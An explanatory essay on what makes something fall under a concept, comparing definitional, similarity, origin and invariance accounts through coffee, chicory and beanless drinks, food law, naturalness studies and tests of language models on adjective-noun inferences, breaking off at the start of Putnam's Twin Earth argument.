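# What makes something one concept rather than another: process and origin versus surface similarity, and whether machines follow the difference

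## What makes something one concept rather than another

A concept is a capacity, in a mind or a machine, to group things as the same kind and to draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept of coffee can tell coffee from tea, and can also guess that a cup nobody has tasted is probably bitter and may keep a person awake. Psychologists study concepts to explain how people sort and reason, while philosophers mostly want to know how thoughts can be about things. Philosophers also disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main options: a representation in the mind, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. Defining a concept as a capacity is compatible with the first two, since a representation may be what gives a thinker the ability.

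Decaf and chicory brew, a drink made from roasted chicory root, are both hot, brown and bitter, and neither has much caffeine. Yet most people count decaf as coffee and chicory brew as a substitute for it. This raises the membership question: what makes a particular thing, such as a drink, fall under a concept, such as coffee?

The identity question is what makes two thinkers, or one thinker at two times, have the same concept. Suppose a barista thinks of coffee as a drink made from the roasted seeds of certain plants, and a child thinks of it as the bitter brown stuff that adults have at breakfast. They agree that decaf is coffee but may well disagree about a drink made from chicory. If they have the same concept, the child is mistaken about coffee, but if they have two concepts, neither is mistaken and they just mean different things by the word. An answer to the membership question does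 not settle which is the case. Even if being coffee depends entirely on the plant, the child may have the concept of coffee and know very little about coffee.

### Definitions and their counterexamples

The oldest answer to the membership question is the definitional account. On this account, a thing falls under a concept when it has a set of features that are each necessary and together sufficient. The usual example is *bachelor*, defined as an unmarried man. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, treats a definition as a function that takes properties and returns a verdict, and gives an example from jury service in London. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, the jury had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that somebody had previously stolen it, and that the accused knew it was stolen. Each condition was necessary for a conviction, and the three together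 were sufficient.

People seem to expect a concept to be defined by a list of features. In a 1956 experiment, Jerome Bruner and colleagues showed students 81 pictures that varied along four dimensions and asked them to discover the rule behind a category. The students tended to find rules of the form "this feature and that feature" most easily. The account is also simple, because a single list of features would explain how people learn a concept, how they sort things with it and what it refers to.

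Few definitions of concepts survive counterexamples. Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. A person who reads the time off a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief but does not seem to know the time. Philosophers have spent decades trying to repair the definition without agreeing on a replacement. Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier made a similar point about games, which seem to have no single feature in common.

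Coffee is a smaller example of the same problem. The definition "a bitter brown drink containing caffeine" wrongly excludes decaf. "A drink brewed from the roasted seeds of the coffee plant" includes decaf and excludes chicory, but it does so by mentioning where the drink came from. The definitional account therefore specifies the form of an answer but not its content. A definition can list tastes or origins, and these will classify drinks differently.

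### Resemblance to a typical case, or to remembered ones

Psychologists also criticized the definitional account because people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. People judge apples more typical of fruit than plums, for example, and are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit. These typicality effects do not contradict the definitional account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but the account does not explain them, since every item that meets a definition meets it equally.

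The similarity account holds that membership in a concept depends on resemblance, either to a typical case (a prototype) or to remembered cases (exemplars). In an early demonstration in 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele made two prototype patterns, each of nine randomly scattered dots, and asked people to sort distorted versions of them. People found this fairly easy, and afterwards they could also sort the original prototypes, which they had never seen. This looked like evidence that they had mentally averaged the examples. Exemplar theorists answered that a prototype would be easy to sort without averaging, because it resembles many of the remembered examples.

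The difference between the two versions is clearest in their formulas, which Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026) set side by side in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*. They do this for an experiment in which people learned to sort fourteen nonsense words into categories A and B. Each word has six letters, with two possible letters for each position. The typical A word might be *gafuzi* and the typical B word *livamo*. Most words in a category differ from its typical word by one letter, but each category has an exception. For example, *livazo* belongs to A, although it is only one letter away from *livamo*.

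An exemplar model starts from the distance between the word to be sorted, i, and a remembered word, j:

d(i, j) = Σₘ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|

Here m runs over the dimensions, which in this case are the six letter positions. The value of word i on dimension m is xᵢₘ, coded as 0 or 1. The weight wₘ is the share of attention that the learner gives to that dimension, and the weights add up to 1. The model then converts distance into similarity:

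s(i, j) = exp(−c × d(i, j))

The symbol exp stands for the exponential function, and c is the learner's sensitivity, a positive number that controls how steeply similarity falls as distance grows. An item has distance 0 from itself and so similarity 1. Every further step of distance multiplies the similarity by the same fraction, which means that close neighbours count for much more than remote ones. Last comes the choice rule, which gives the probability that the learner answers "A":

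P(A | i) = Σ s(i, a) / (Σ s(i, a) + Σ s(i, b))

The sums run over every remembered member a of category A and every remembered member b of category B. A prototype model uses the same formulas but compares only with the typical word in each category.

With equal weights and c set at 12, the prototype model gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000 that a learner will answer "A" for *livazo*, because the word is one letter from the typical B word and five from the typical A word. The exemplar model gives about 0.8 if the learner has already met *livazo* as an A, because that memory contributes a similarity of 1, more than all the B words put together. At c = 6 this drops to about 0.5, because the learner no longer separates *livazo* well from the B words around it. As Hutchinson and colleagues point out, a prototype model cannot get both the ordinary words and the exceptions right. Exemplar models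 typically fit well-learned categories better.

The formulas don't specify which dimensions to include. If "came from a coffee plant" can be a heavily weighted dimension, a similarity model can count decaf as coffee and exclude chicory, but it then differs little from the view it was supposed to oppose. The similarity account is distinctive only if it is limited to surface similarity, which is similarity in directly observable properties such as look, taste or texture.

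An account of concepts based only on surface similarity has trouble explaining considered judgements. Biologists class whales and bats together as mammals, though they look little alike. Most people, including children, hold that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Many psychologists trace this judgement to essentialism, the belief that something hidden inside a thing makes it what it is.

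If having the same concept required having the same prototype, few people would share any concepts. *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (Machery, 2009) reports from earlier experiments that different people's typicality ratings correlate at only about 0.5, while the same person's ratings on two occasions correlate at about 0.8.

### Four claims behind the word "process"

A natural reply to the similarity account is that process matters and appearance does not. At least four separate claims go under that description.

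On the origin account, whether a thing belongs to a concept depends on its source, how it was made or what it descended from. Decaf is coffee because it comes from coffee beans, and chicory would not be coffee even if it tasted the same.

On the invariance account, what stays the same under a set of allowed changes determines the concept. A triangle is still a triangle after someone slides, turns or enlarges it. "Process" here means a change that someone could make to a thing, even if no one ever has.

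On the procedure account, having a concept means having a procedure that can produce or recognise its instances. For example, a person who can test any whole number by dividing it by two has the concept of an even number. Some researchers model concepts as small programs. The procedure belongs to the thinker and need not have played any part in the instance's history.

The philosophers Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye have defended a historical account of concept identity, in which two thinkers' uses express the same concept because they descend from the same original use. On this view, the child and the barista share the concept of coffee because each picked up the word from speakers who had picked it up from others, going back to the same original use.

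These claims can imply different answers about a single case. Suppose spilled ink dries on a page in the shape of a capital A. If the relevant process is somebody writing a letter, the origin account excludes the blot. The invariance account includes it, since sliding and resizing would make it match a printed A. A procedure that recognises letters by their outline also accepts it, though one that recovers the pen strokes may find none. The historical account determines only whether two readers who argue about the blot mean the same thing by "the letter A", not whether the blot is one. An ornate Gothic A reverses some of these results, because it descends from the same letter as the plain one but can't be made to match it by sliding, turning or resizing.

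Each claim also faces a problem of its own. Someone can test whether a number is even by dividing it by two or by looking at its last digit. The two procedures always give the same answer, so a defender of the procedure account has to say whether they make one concept or two. Defenders of the historical account need a way to tell when one concept has become two. Hampton observes that small changes to the rules of rugby do not threaten the game's identity, whereas the pupil at Rugby School who, in the famous story, picked up the ball and ran with it created the need for a new concept. That new concept still descends from the concept of football, so descent alone cannot be enough to make two concepts the same.

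### Otsuka's four mathematical approaches

In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2024) sorts theories of concepts by the mathematics that suits them. Otsuka distinguishes theories based on abstraction, similarity, function and invariance, and finds each kind in philosophy, psychology and machine learning.

Abstraction is the definitional account expressed in algebraic terms. We form the concept *mammal* by ignoring the differences between humans, tigers and dogs, and *animal* by ignoring more differences. The result is a lattice, a hierarchy in which any group of concepts has a nearest common generalisation above it and a nearest common specialisation below. The more features a concept requires, the fewer things fall under it. Early expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions, stored their knowledge in this form.

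The similarity approach replaces the lattice with a space that has a measure of distance, as in the exemplar formula, and treats a concept as a cluster of points. Neural networks that represent words as long lists of numbers, with related words close together, are examples of this approach.

Otsuka's functional approach starts from the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze's complaint about abstraction. Cherries and raw meat are both red, juicy and edible, but *red juicy food* is hardly a concept worth having, because no law connects those features. An animal's way of breathing, however, has to suit its way of moving, so only some combinations of animal traits are possible, and grasping the concept of an animal means grasping that constraint. Geometrically, the possible cases lie on a curved surface inside the space of all combinations of traits. In a network that has learned such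 a surface for human faces, one can move smoothly along it from one face to another, and the faces in between are all plausible.

In the invariance approach, let φ map things to their representations, and let g be any change in an allowed set. The representation is invariant when φ(g(x)) = φ(x) for every thing x and every such g. For example, a face gets the same label whether it is seen from the left or the right. Otsuka pairs this with equivariance, in which the representation changes in step with the thing, so a system can register which way the face has turned as well as whose face it is.

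The definitional account clearly corresponds to abstraction, the similarity account to similarity, and the invariance account to invariance. The procedure account partly matches the functional approach, because a system that has learned the surface of possible faces can generate new ones. The origin and historical accounts have no counterpart, because all four kinds of mathematics take an object's features, or an image of it, as input. Two cups with identical contents, one brewed from beans and the other assembled in a laboratory, would be represented by the same point unless somebody added provenance by hand as another feature.

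### Several structures in one mind

People may use a mix of prototypes, exemplars and theories. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers long debated the three but gradually accepted that all of them play a part in sorting and inference, even for the same subject matter. A theory here is a body of causal knowledge, such as knowing that a person with flu has a virus that causes a runny nose. Expertise can change the mix. When researchers asked landscapers, taxonomists and park workers to generalise about trees, their answers often followed hypotheses about causes, whereas a similarity model would have predicted reliance on typical trees.

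Because of this variety, Machery would drop "concept" from psychology and speak only of prototypes, exemplars and theories. Psychologists use "concept" for the body of knowledge about something that a person retrieves by default when thinking about it. As evidence for default retrieval, people are equally quick to confirm that skunks stink whether or not the sentence they have just read had anything to do with smell. But this knowledge comes in three kinds, which differ in what they contain and in the computations that use them. Prototypes hold statistics, exemplars hold individual cases, and theories hold causes. A category is useful to science when its members share many properties that scientists can discover, and these three kinds share few.

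The psychologist Barbara Malt, in *Why We Should Do Without Concepts* (2010), agreed that looking for a theory of concepts is not useful, but doubted that any real boundary separates default knowledge from the rest of what a person knows. Harnad (2010), in *Eliminating the "concept" concept*, supported the proposal and wanted to talk instead about category detectors, inborn or acquired. Weiskopf (2010), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, took the same evidence to show that there are several kinds of concept, and Hampton, in *Concept talk cannot be avoided*, replied that the three systems are closely integrated in the mind. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, disputed the opening premise that only default knowledge counts. This objection seems a good one, since what a person works out on reflection about chicory is surely part of how that person thinks about coffee.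 The proposal concerns a name for stored knowledge, not the capacity to group things, which prototypes, exemplars and theories could all serve.

Machery's criterion for counting concepts within one person remains useful despite the dispute. Under it, two pieces of knowledge belong to different concepts if retrieving one does not make the other easier to retrieve, or if they give conflicting verdicts and the person treats both as equally authoritative. Suppose a drinker judges chicory to be coffee by its taste, but not coffee by the label on the packet. If the drinker defers to the label, they have one concept and a rule of thumb that sometimes misleads. If they treat both judgements as equally authoritative, they have two concepts.

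Machery offers no such criterion for two people, arguing that psychology has no explanatory use for one, so whether the child and the barista share a concept remains unsettled. It is also hard to say when one person keeps the same concept over time. The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes that a concept stays the same because it remains connected to stores of information that persist while their contents change. Machery's main objection, in a 2026 review with the same title as Shea's book, *Concepts at the Interface*, is that thinking about cats can also lead a person to think about poetry, so Shea needs a principled reason to exclude knowledge of poetry from the store for *cat*.

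### Pulling process and appearance apart

In ordinary life, things with the same origin usually look alike, so most everyday sorting is no evidence for any account in particular. The useful cases are those in which process and appearance disagree. Take an ordinary cup of filter coffee as the standard of comparison:

| | Similar appearance | Different appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same process | Typical case: another cup of filter coffee. Both accounts: coffee. | Variant: a spoonful of dry instant granules. Origin: coffee. Surface similarity: not coffee. |
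| Different process | Lookalike: chicory brew. Origin: not coffee. Surface similarity: coffee. | Unrelated thing: orange juice. Both accounts: not coffee. |

A variant falls under a concept but looks unlike the typical case, while a lookalike resembles the typical case but does not fall under the concept. We can tell the accounts apart only by testing them on such cases. In the nonsense-word experiments, for example, exemplar models lost their advantage over prototype models when the experimenters removed the exceptions from the word lists, and the advantage grew when they added more. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that people may have been categorizing the words in the same way throughout, and that data without exceptions could not reveal it.

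The meaning of "process" in the table depends on the account. For a geometric figure it is an allowed change, and for a handwritten letter it may be the sequence of pen strokes. The historical account needs an example about uses of a word instead of cups. It would compare two speakers who hold very different beliefs about coffee but learned the word from a common source with two who hold similar beliefs but coined their words independently.

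A test needs both variants and lookalikes. A person or machine that calls every drink coffee will get all the variants right, and one that accepts only filter coffee will correctly reject every lookalike. Tracking a concept means reliably including variants and excluding lookalikes, for the reason given by the account in question. That reason is the hard part to establish. An exemplar model puts *livazo* in category A only because it has stored that word with that label, so a correct answer about a variant is weak evidence unless the variant is new to the person or machine sorting it.

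## Coffee: defined by taste or by how it is made

Coffee is a good first case because manufacturers already make most of the variants and lookalikes that a test needs. Making coffee usually involves five stages: growing the plant, taking the seeds (beans) out of its fruit, roasting them, grinding them, and extracting the soluble part with water. For nearly every stage, there is a drink, on sale or in a laboratory, that skips or changes it.

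### From the plant to the cup

Chicory brew is made in almost the same way as coffee, but from a different plant. Manufacturers dry, roast and grind the root, and water extracts the flavour. If coffee is defined by its origin, chicory brew is excluded only because it doesn't come from the coffee plant, and that term covers many species. Aisala, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2023) note in *Proof of Concept for Cell Culture-Based Coffee* that botanists recognise 124 species of coffee, though two of them, Arabica and Robusta, supply the world market.

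Makers of "beanless" coffee also change the plant, but they try to keep the chemistry. Atomo, a start-up in Seattle, advertises a drink that reconstructs 28 compounds found in coffee beans. The BBC's *New beanless 'coffee' emerges but does it taste any good?* lists date seeds, sunflower seed extract, pea protein, fenugreek and added caffeine among the ingredients. The trade publication Just Drinks lists several competitors, many of which use chicory, dates, barley or legumes. If having the right molecules makes a drink coffee, the coffee plant is just one way of getting them. But someone still has to decide which molecules matter. *What's the Point of Beanless Coffee?*, by the journalist Ross Anderson, puts the number of compounds Atomo reproduces at roughly 40.

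A drink can also come from the coffee plant but not from its seed. Cascara, the dried pulp of the coffee fruit, is brewed this way, and Aisala and colleagues made a drink from leaf cells. They cut small squares from the leaves of Arabica seedlings and kept them in the dark on a growth medium for two to four weeks, until a mass of unspecialised cells formed. They multiplied these cells in a bioreactor, freeze-dried them, roasted the powder at 225 °C and brewed it. The powder contained 0.22 mg of caffeine per gram, compared with 8.59 mg in roasted beans. In Food Ingredients First's *Researchers reveal lab-grown coffee recipe to create cellular agriculture-based brews*, one of the researchers says the drink is "100% real coffee, not a substitute". On the origin account, whether that is true depends on whether "comes from coffee" means the species or the seed, and people have never had to choose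 between the two in ordinary usage.

Decaffeination and co-fermentation are usually done between harvest and roasting. Decaffeination removes one compound from the green beans and leaves the plant, the seed and the later stages unchanged. Co-fermentation adds something, usually fruit or yeast, while the beans ferment. *Kluyveromyces lactis and Saccharomyces cerevisiae for Fermentation of Four Different Coffee Varieties* describes trials in which added microbes changed the roasted coffee's aromas but did not significantly change its scores for flavour, body and aftertaste. A coffee fermented with strawberries may taste more of fruit than of coffee. Some people might call it adulterated, but few would deny that it is coffee.

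Roasting accounts for much of the familiar taste. A trained panel described the drink made from unroasted leaf cells as smelling of honey and tea, and rated its bitterness 1.6 out of 10. The roasted versions scored between 5.9 and 6.5. A drink brewed from unroasted beans therefore comes from the right source but has very little of the taste. Grinding seems to matter least, since it mainly speeds up extraction.

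Changes at the last stage rarely make anyone doubt that a drink is coffee. Cold brew steeps in chilled water for 12 to 24 hours. Instant coffee is extracted and dried in a factory, and the customer adds water back. A latte usually contains more milk than coffee, but people still order it as a coffee.

### Scoring five drinks on look and taste

The exemplar formula from the previous section can classify these drinks by surface similarity alone. Suppose a drinker remembers two coffees, filter coffee and espresso, and two drinks that are not coffee, black tea and hot chocolate. The scores below are illustrative, not measured. The drinker gives each of the four dimensions a quarter of their attention, and the sensitivity c is 10. Under the origin rule, a drink is coffee if it is made from coffee beans.

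| Drink | Darkness | Bitterness | Roasted aroma | Creaminess | Model's probability of "coffee" | Origin rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter coffee (remembered) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | | coffee |
| Espresso (remembered) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | | coffee |
| Black tea (remembered) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | | not coffee |
| Hot chocolate (remembered) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | | not coffee |
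| Decaf | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.90 | coffee |
| Cold brew | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.78 | coffee |
| Latte | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.03 | coffee |
| Chicory brew | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.85 | not coffee |
| Beanless, black | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.32 | not coffee |

Chicory differs from filter coffee by 0.1 in bitterness and 0.2 in aroma, so the distance between them is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 and their similarity is exp(−0.75), or about 0.47. Chicory's similarity to espresso is 0.06, to tea 0.08 and to hot chocolate 0.01. The two coffees therefore account for about 85% of its total similarity to the four drinks.

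The formula classifies the latte and the chicory brew differently from the origin rule. It classifies the black beanless drink the same way, but only because I gave that drink a taste close to tea's, following Anderson's report that the company's black cold brew looked strikingly like coffee but tasted more like iced fruit tea. The formula would classify a beanless drink as coffee if it imitated the taste better.

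At this sensitivity, no set of attention weights raises the latte's probability of being classified as coffee above about 0.13, because hot chocolate is closer to the latte than either coffee is on all four dimensions. No set lowers chicory's probability below 0.5 either. If the drinker remembers a latte as a coffee, the probability for the next latte rises to 0.76. But it rises just as much for a beanless latte with the same look and taste, and such a drink exists. Anderson thought the company's oat-milk latte could pass for real coffee because the milk hid whatever was odd about the brew.

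Real tasting data support the same conclusion. Aisala and colleagues had eight trained assessors score a diluted dark roast, the leaf-cell coffees and an instant chicory drink on twelve attributes of smell and taste, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The published mean scores for chicory differ from those for the dark roast by an average of 1.5 points per attribute, ignoring the direction of the difference. The three roasted leaf-cell coffees are only slightly closer to the dark roast, at 1.3 to 1.4 points, and all three are closer to chicory than to the dark roast. These figures are rough because they come from eight assessors and one conventional coffee. Still, they give little support for calling the leaf-cell drink coffee and the chicory drink a substitute on the basis of taste.

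### What the law requires

Legislators have had to define coffee, mainly to stop people selling other things under its name. The European Union's *Directive 1999/4/EC* (1999) requires "coffee extract", which includes instant coffee, to be made from roasted coffee beans "using only water as the medium of extraction". It prohibits hydrolysis with an added acid or base. Hydrolysis breaks large molecules into smaller ones, and would let a factory dissolve parts of the bean that ordinary brewing leaves in the grounds.

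The same directive has limits on composition:

| Product | Coffee-based dry matter, by weight | Other contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dried extract | at least 95% | nothing that does not derive from the extraction of coffee |
| Paste | 70–85% | nothing that does not derive from the extraction of coffee |
| Liquid extract | 15–55% | up to 12% edible sugars |

An extract labelled "decaffeinated" may contain caffeine up to 0.3% of its coffee-based dry matter. The directive sets this limit on content but has no rule about how to remove the caffeine.

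The directive defines chicory extract separately, in nearly the same words as coffee extract. Manufacturers must again start from the roasted product, use only water and avoid hydrolysis with an acid or a base. Dried chicory extract must also reach 95% dry matter. Some allowances differ, such as the 35% sugar that liquid chicory extract may contain. But the main difference between instant coffee and instant chicory in European law is the plant, as the origin account would predict.

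Food Standards Australia New Zealand's *Standard 2.10.4 Miscellaneous standards for other foods* (2026) defines coffee itself as the product of roasting coffee beans, grinding them, or both. Taken literally, this includes unroasted ground beans and excludes the leaf-cell powder, which isn't made from beans. Decaffeinated coffee may contain up to 1 g of caffeine per kilogram of dry matter, and decaffeinated instant coffee up to 3 g, the same as the European limit. The leaf-cell powder contains 0.22 g per kilogram, well below both limits.

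Elsewhere, the rules mainly concern how much of something else a product may contain. The International Coffee Council's *Mixtures and substitutes* (2022) explains that members of the International Coffee Agreement are supposed to ban the name "coffee" for products made with less than the equivalent of 95% green coffee. Practice varies. Colombia's law of 1931 requires pure coffee. Mexico lets producers use the name with up to 10% sugar, and calls the product a "coffee mixture" from 11% to 30%. India permits up to 49% chicory in roast and ground coffee. In the United States, an executive at the beanless start-up told the farm-news outlet Agri-Pulse that coffee, unlike milk, has no legal standard of identity. The National Coffee Association disputes this.

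### History and content in judgements about food

Research on the word "natural" offers more direct evidence than fraud laws that people care about an item's history, because such laws only weakly indicate how people ordinarily think. In *The Meaning of "Natural"*, the psychologist Paul Rozin (2005) asked American college students and adults from the Philadelphia jury pool to rate how natural various things were before and after changes such as freezing, mixing, domestication and genetic engineering. Processing history affected the ratings more than content did. For example, inserting a single gene lowered ratings a great deal, but participants rated a cocker spaniel only modestly less natural than a wolf, even though breeders have changed it enormously.

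These changes affect both process and content, so Rozin tried to change the process alone by doing something to a food and then undoing it. In a follow-up experiment, 97 adults waiting at Philadelphia's main railway station rated the naturalness of types of water from 0 to 100, and another 99 rated tomato paste. One sequence removed the minerals from spring water and then put them back. Another added minerals to mineral-free water and then took them out. The tomato paste went through the same two sequences with sugar.

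Participants rated the end product far less natural than the original even though its content was the same in every case, so process alone was enough to change their judgement. Ratings fell by 29 and 31 points for the two water sequences, and by about 20 and 21 points for tomato paste.

Rozin also tested whether process matters more than content by comparing the twice-processed item, whose content matches the original, with the once-processed item, whose content does not. Participants rated the twice-processed item lower in all four sequences, but only by 2 to 7 points, and only two of the differences met Rozin's threshold for significance. A later comparison of two cultures found the opposite emphasis for genetically modified food. Ratings depended on whether the mixed genes came from closely or distantly related species, so content mattered at least as much as process. There is solid evidence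 that process matters, but weaker evidence that it matters more than content.

Instant coffee resembles Rozin's sequences, since the factory takes the water out and the drinker puts it back. People may well rate it less natural than filter coffee. But Rozin asked about naturalness, not category membership, and presumably everyone at the station would have agreed that the twice-processed water was water. Participants may also have doubted that anyone can remove an additive completely. The experiments do rule out the idea that people judge food only by what they believe is in it.

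### Where a pure origin rule fails

Something can come from a coffee plant without counting as coffee. The caffeine removed from the beans during decaffeination grew inside a coffee seed, but it is a white powder that nobody would call coffee. A second brew from used grounds is still made from roasted coffee beans and hot water, but since 1958 Nicaragua has prohibited the sale of coffee powder that has already lost the constituents responsible for its aroma and taste. The Democratic Republic of the Congo lists cascara as a coffee substitute, although it comes from the coffee fruit.

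A defender of the origin account can reply that the rule should list permitted steps, which would include removing the caffeine from the bean but not keeping only the caffeine. This gives the right answers, but origin does not explain why some steps are permitted and others are not. The natural explanation is that decaf keeps most of what people drink coffee for and caffeine powder does not, which appeals to taste and purpose. Brazil's rules explicitly include taste as well as origin. Roasted coffee sold there must come from coffee beans, and under a 2010 regulation it must also score at least four out of ten for overall quality in the cup.

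Classifying coffee by purpose can also give a different answer from classifying it by origin. The beanless start-up's executive told Agri-Pulse that coffee is "more of an experience", built around an expected taste and a dose of caffeine, and compared it to tea, a word that once meant one plant and now covers many infusions. Like the earlier definition by bitterness and caffeine, this one excludes decaf, and it may exclude some lattes. The comparison with tea is harder to dismiss, because a drink is partly an artefact, something people make for a use. People often classify artefacts by use, as in the psychologist Frank Keil's example of a coffeepot converted into a bird feeder.

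Custom also affects what counts as coffee. Farmers in the Philippines roast rice and corn and sell them as "rice coffee" and "corn coffee", which officials there regard as mislabelling. In replies to the International Coffee Council, Haiti, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo mentioned Nescafé products as imported "substitutes". Some of those products may be mixtures, but the replies suggest that even instant coffee may not count as real coffee where people are used to roasting beans at home. Barbara Malt found that people do not call tea "water", though it is nearly all H₂O, which likewise suggests that composition alone does not determine what people call a drink.

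Perhaps people apply two standards at once. Tobia (2017) reports that when a liquid has the superficial features of water without its deeper nature, people agree that it is water in one sense but ultimately not truly water in another. On this view, they associate the category with two sets of criteria, one based on superficial features and the other on deeper causal properties. Chicory coffee fits this pattern well, since a host can offer it as "coffee" without exactly lying, even though a guest could reply, without misunderstanding, that it isn't really coffee.

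If that is right, neither account explains the whole concept. Origin mostly determines what counts as coffee when two drinks taste alike but come from different plants, while taste and purpose seem to matter more when all the candidates come from the coffee plant.

### Whether language models think a modified thing is still the thing

Researchers have tested language models on many inferences like "decaf coffee is coffee", which go from a modified noun to the plain noun. With some adjectives the inference usually holds, as in *homemade soup*. With others, such as *fake* and *counterfeit*, it often fails. Most people say that a counterfeit watch is still a watch but a counterfeit dollar is not a dollar. To judge these cases, a speaker has to know what makes something a watch or a dollar as well as what the adjective means.

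*Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) compared language models with people on 798 adjective-noun pairs. Each question took the form "Is a fake watch still a watch?", with five possible answers from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". The pairs combined 12 adjectives with 102 nouns. Of the pairs, 180 never occurred in a large collection of web text, so they were probably not in the models' training data. The models were the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, Mixtral and Qwen 2, all released in 2023 or 2024.

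The researchers first gave the models short stories that made the answer clear to people. For instance, a fake crowd is still a crowd if it consists of hired actors, but not if it consists of painted dummies. The larger recent models, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral, performed about as well as people. Nearly all the models did as well on the unseen pairs as on common ones, so they probably had not just memorised the answers.

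People disagree when they are given no story, so the team compared the full distributions of people's and models' answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Llama 3 70B came closest to people, with an average distance of 0.17, and its answers were reasonably close to theirs on 75% of the pairs. It did worse where an adjective had an unusual effect. People were divided on whether a *homemade cat* is a cat, presumably because some pictured something knitted, but most models were confident that it is. Most models also answered "Definitely yes" when asked whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence, while people tended to choose "Probably yes".

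A model could get many of these right by resemblance alone. A counterfeit scarf is like a counterfeit purse, which is still a purse, so the scarf is probably still a scarf. In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) built a program that reasons this way. Much like the exemplar model, it stores people's answers for 279 common pairs and predicts the answers for a new pair from up to five of the most similar ones. On unseen pairs its best average was 0.25, against 0.17 for Llama 3 70B, and its errors explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's errors. It failed badly on *homemade money* because nearly all the homemade things it had stored were genuine. The team concluded that neither people nor the model rely on analogy alone. That seems fair, although a program with more than 279 stored pairs might have done better.

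Later results are less encouraging. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reports three tests of twelve models from the LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma2 families. The test closest to the chicory coffee case checks whether a model is misled by a word inside another word. For example, a trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 96%, and larger models were not reliably better. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 scored 77%, while the 9-billion-parameter version scored 45%.

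Another test covers inferences such as that a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant is not a small animal. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on it. A model that always gives the same answer gets that score when the test has equal numbers of yes and no items, so those five may not have been judging the phrases at all. Dhar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, which recovered the right answers at better than chance. The information was present to some degree, but the experiment does not establish that the models used it. These models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

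None of this work examines the coffee drinks in this section, and there seems to be no published study that does. A good one would have to separate source, taste and wording, because a model might say that chicory coffee is coffee merely because the phrase contains the word. Eight familiar items cover all the combinations:

| Item | From coffee beans | Tastes roughly like filter coffee | "Coffee" in the name |
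| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decaf coffee | yes | yes | yes |
| Americano (espresso with hot water) | yes | yes | no |
| Green coffee, brewed unroasted | yes | no | yes |
| Latte | yes | no | no |
| Chicory coffee | no | yes | yes |
| Roasted barley drink | no | yes | no |
| Coffee-shop lemonade | no | no | yes |
| Lemonade | no | no | no |

The experimenter should test invented drinks as well as familiar ones, since a model will have read many times that decaf is coffee. The invented drinks should be described but not named. One might be made from roasted coffee beans but treated so that it tastes of lemons. Another might be made from roasted acorns but taste so much like filter coffee that expert tasters cannot tell them apart. A model that follows surface similarity should classify the acorn drink as coffee and reject the lemon-flavored one, while a model that follows origin should do the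 reverse. The set should also include caffeine powder and used coffee grounds, to detect a model that classifies anything derived from coffee beans as coffee.

People should answer the same questions on the same five-point scale, because their answers may well be divided. It would also help to ask not only whether the acorn drink is coffee but also what follows from that, such as whether a failed coffee harvest in Brazil would raise the drink's price. If a model classifies the drink as not coffee but predicts that its price will rise with the price of coffee beans, it has learned what to call the drink without making the inferences that follow from the label.

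## Water: chemical make-up, use, and the history of a word

Water seems a simpler case than coffee because it doesn't have to be roasted or brewed and has a chemical formula. "Water is H₂O" has therefore become the standard philosophical example of a membership rule that ignores both appearance and use. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the example famous, using it mainly to argue about the identity question.

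### Putnam's Twin Earth argument

Putnam (1973) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O. It is another compound with a long formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water". The argument goes as follows:

1. In 1750, before modern chemistry, a man called Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same beliefs, sensations and habits concerning the liquid they call "water". (The story has to ignore the H₂O in Oscar's own body.)
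2. Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and not to XYZ. His double's word applies to XYZ and not to H₂O.
3. If two words apply to different things, they differ in meaning.
4. So Oscar and his double mean different things by "water", although they are in the same internal state.
5. A person's internal state therefore does not determine what that person's words mean.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Putnam explains this step by saying that speakers tie the word to samples. "Water" applies to whatever is the same kind of liquid as most of what they and the people around them have called "water". Chemists have to find out what counts as the same kind, so the word could already apply only to H₂O before anyone knew what H₂O was. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets, and would correct themselves once they had analysed the liquid.

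Step 2 also contains an answer to the membership question, namely that XYZ is a lookalike and not water. Putnam expected readers to agree. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, asked 600 people about this story and similar ones involving gold and tigers, and analysed the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read one story and chose one of three statements. For the water stories, the answers were:

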